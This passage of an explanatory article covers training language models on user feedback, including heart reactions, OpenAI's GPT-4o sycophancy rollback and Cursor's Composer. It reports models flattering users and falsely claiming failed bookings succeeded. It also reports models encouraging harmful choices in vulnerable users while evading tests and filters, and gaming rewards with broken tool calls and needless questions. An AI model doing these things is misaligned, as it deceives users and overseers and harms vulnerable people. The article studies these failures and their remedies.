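| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain means about 1,280 hearts per million answers instead of 1,000. The helpfulness score, which came from a separate reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, fell as the hearts increased.

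People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The training therefore favoured saying goodbye. One of the new versions greeted a user with "Hello! It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. The version with the highest weight said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was typing gibberish.

Goodbyes explain little of the 28% gain in hearts, though. If about 2% more answers contain "bye" and each is twice as likely to get a heart, total hearts rise by only about 2%. Most of the rest probably came from a more cheerful tone, which Han and colleagues noticed when they read the answers and which some users may like. But both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions, and a chatbot that doesn't ask what the user needs is likely to be less useful.

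### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because of its sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the several already used in training. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it more recent data.

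The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI believes that the changes each looked beneficial on their own but together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the main reward puts an honest answer 3 points ahead of a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. The honest answer still leads by 0.6 points after any two changes, but the flattering answer leads by 0.6 after all three.

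It is unclear how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that user feedback had probably amplified the shift, and did not publish measurements of each change's separate effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The update did well on standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but that test relied partly on thumbs ratings, so it was likely to miss the same problems as the training. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded well, and later said that this decision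 was wrong.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy and could block a release over problems with behaviour or personality, even when the metrics were good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let some volunteers try certain models early and comment on them directly.

### How sycophantic models are now

Models can become sycophantic before they are trained on human feedback, though the episode made that feedback a natural thing to blame. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models after each stage of their training. One of its three tests measured how often a model sided with an opinion the user had expressed. The models did so about 72% of the time before instruction tuning and between 80% and 92% of the time after it. Preference training, the next stage, increased sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons,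 by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one model, OLMo 3, agreement with users' opinions then rose by another 12 points during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

None of these models were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from a live product, so the results don't rule out that the signal OpenAI added contributed to sycophancy. They do suggest that models already tend to agree with users before they are trained on user feedback. If so, removing that feedback would leave much of the sycophancy in place.

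In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. They told each model which way a user was leaning on a decision, then counted the arguments on each side in its reply. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This measure of sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024. A Russian news report, *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (Губайловский), describes a Stanford study that found agreement with users was one of three weaknesses that had got worse.

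Such results depend heavily on the test. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites evidence that models behave quite differently when a user asks a question than when the user states the same thing. It also notes that researchers usually use another model to score the answers without checking whether people would also consider the behaviour sycophantic.

A study by Myra Cheng and others, published in *Science* in March 2026, suggests that users want more flattery, which affects what their feedback will teach. Lee's Korean summary, *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), reports that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49 percentage points more often than people did. In an experiment with 2,405 participants, those who talked to a sycophantic model became surer they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted the model more and were keener to use it again. *From Preference Data to Personalization*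 (2026) adds that the models also endorsed unsafe and unethical behaviour.

Conlon and Schwardmann, by contrast, found a slight preference for less sycophancy. Their 1,500 participants made decisions about matters such as investments and donations, some after talking to an ordinary chatbot and others after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic. They rated the more sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These differences are tiny, but they count against the idea that users always reward more flattery. The two studies are compatible if people like some validation and current models already provide about as much as they want. The subject probably matters too, since someone who has just quarrelled with a friend may want more support than someone choosing between shares and bonds.

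### Manipulating the few users who reward it

Average preferences can hide a minority of users who reward something harmful. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, with other language models playing the users. They repeatedly used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with ordinary safety training, on these users' approval and disapproval.

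In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed and users couldn't see that it had. They marked the model down for reporting the error, and it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs, and rewarded the model for encouraging them. It learned to do so within a few rounds of training.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the second setting respond well to harmful encouragement, and the rest reward sensible advice. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% while still giving everyone else sensible advice. Each conversation began with background about the user, which let the model tell the groups apart.

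A model can gain approval by treating vulnerable users differently, and the change is hard to notice. Suppose 20 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and each approval counts as +1 and each disapproval as −1. Giving everyone good advice scores 980 − 20 = 960, while encouraging everyone's harmful wishes scores −960. Encouraging harmful wishes only in the 20 vulnerable users and giving everyone else good advice scores 1,000. A company that looked only at the total would see approval rise by about 4% and might well release the model.

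The researchers told the simulated users how to behave, and the background for vulnerable users usually included hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Williams and colleagues report that the result held without such hints. They also found similar harmful behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. No direct replication seems to have appeared since, and training models to exploit real vulnerable people would be unethical. The nearest evidence from real people is a study by Wen and others, also from 2024, in which models trained with RLHF learned to mislead human evaluators about whether answers were correct. Evaluators are probably harder to exploit individually than users, because the model usually has no information about them.

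### How Cursor's model avoided bad marks

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns from people using it to write software. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions to the current version into rewards, updates the model, and releases the new version if a set of tests shows no serious decline. It tracks signals including whether users keep the model's changes to their code and whether they send a dissatisfied message afterwards.

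In a live comparison, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and responses were 10.3% faster. The gains are modest, but they reflect what users want more directly than heart reactions do, because programmers have a reason to remove code that doesn't work.

Composer also learned two ways to avoid negative rewards. One involved tool calls, the instructions it must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid call. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because those attempts were never penalised.

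If success earns +1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 30% chance of solving a task, an honest attempt earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. A broken call earns 0 because it is discarded. Training makes failed attempts less likely, and some of their probability shifts to broken calls, which aren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples with a reward of −1, which makes them worse than an honest attempt.

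The other way was to ask the user to clarify instead of changing any code. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, so it could avoid a bad mark by making none. Asking is sensible when a request is ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary questions, and the model edited less and less. Cursor noticed the decline and changed the reward. Meta's training, by contrast, made its chatbot ask too few questions. In both cases, the reward reflected what followed a question in the data, not whether the user needed one.

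Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder in a live product, because real users are trying to get something done and won't accept a model that only appears to help. This is plausible for code that fails when run, but less convincing for faults that users don't see. Cursor found the model's excessive questions through monitoring, not from the reward.

### Who reacts and who stays silent

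The people who react to a product aren't a random sample of its users. On Meta's chatbot, hearts clustered in emotional conversations, requests for recommendations and personal writing. After training, hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. ZenML's *reinforcement learning for code generation and agent based development tools* summarises a discussion in which Cursor's team said that thumbs ratings over-represent people who like to click such buttons.

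A small group of users can easily supply most of the positive examples. Suppose 10% of users want company and leave a heart on 1% of answers, while the other 90% want information and leave one on 0.1%. Per 100,000 answers, the first group gives 100 hearts and the second gives 90. A reward model trained on these hearts will learn a lot about comforting people and rather little about facts, but the developer may use it to score both kinds of answer.

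Reactions can also be malicious. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) found that ordinary users could make a model spread false information to others with only a small amount of feedback, if developers trained on it.

Developers then have to decide how to interpret a lack of response. Alexa's system counts a session without a sign of failure as a success. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a code-completion tool that instead records a rejection if the programmer doesn't press Tab to accept a suggestion within ten seconds. Both choices may be reasonable, since a listener has no reason to thank Alexa for the right song, and a programmer has to press a key to use a suggestion. Both can still mislead developers, for example if the programmer was still reading a good suggestion when the ten seconds ran out.

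Meta's reward model treats the absence of a heart as a negative example, although almost every good answer lacks one. Suppose an excellent answer gets a heart 0.3% of the time and a bad one 0.05% of the time. Each missing heart then multiplies the odds that the answer was bad by 0.9995 / 0.997, or about 1.0025, so it takes roughly 280 missing hearts to double the odds. Training on a million examples can detect such small differences by pooling similar answers. But the reward model still can't distinguish a dull correct answer from a wrong one if users give neither a heart.

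Watching what people do avoids some of this bias, because every programmer who receives an edit from Composer either keeps it or doesn't, including those who never click thumbs up or down. But some people keep code without checking it, so keeping it doesn't always mean they approve. Jackson and colleagues expect future models to work for hours before a user looks at the result. They think feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because it will concern a finished piece of work. It will also cover many more decisions, which makes it harder to tell which one was the mistake.

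### Remedies

Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model gave low scores to justified refusals, since users seldom leave a heart on one. They tried the most obvious remedy, which was to use a safety classifier to filter out the conversations causing this before training, but it helped only marginally. They then kept those examples and relied on the separate reward for safety.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini filter harmful conversations out of the training data before each round of training. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting it led to a subtler deception. The model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and began to discourage people from travelling, for instance by mentioning the weather. The filter caught outright lies more easily than this kind of hint, so those conversations stayed in the training data and users' approval reinforced the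 behaviour. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up 75% of the training data.

Combining user feedback with other rewards is better supported. At the lower weight, Meta's chatbot got more hearts without obvious reward hacking, though it still lost some helpfulness and safety. The GPT-4o update shows that changing several parts at once can upset this balance. Han and colleagues suggest, but hadn't tested, rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores well for helpfulness. In a weighted sum, a high enough score for hearts can make up for any loss of helpfulness, and a minimum standard would prevent that.

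Tests on held-out questions can catch a problem only if they include the situations where it occurs. The most harmful models in Williams and colleagues' experiments often scored about the same on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests as before training, and when only 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference. Adding safety examples improved the scores but did not stop the harmful behaviour, so a developer who relied on the tests would have been wrongly reassured.

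Live tests are also weak evidence of better answers when they measure the same signal used in training. Meta's 28% rise in hearts shows that its training worked but doesn't show that the answers got better, and the thumbs in OpenAI's trial had the same limitation. Measures outside the reward are more informative. Cursor found its problem by tracking how often the model edited code, and Amazon sends a sample of Alexa's conversations to human annotators every week.

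Expert testers gave the only warning about GPT-4o before its release. This supports OpenAI's decision to take them more seriously, but one correct hunch doesn't show how often such testers raise false alarms. A warning that a model is "slightly off" is also hard to act on when every metric looks good. Testers could probably give clearer warnings if they had specific things to try, such as describing a reckless plan and seeing whether the model objected.

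OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help with answers that please people at first but disappoint them later. But Han and colleagues warn that long-term signals, such as whether someone keeps using the product, are much harder to model. If a user leaves after fifty answers, their leaving doesn't show which answer was to blame. Rewarding long-term use also won't necessarily discourage flattery, since the people in Cheng's experiment wanted to go back to the model that had told them they were right.
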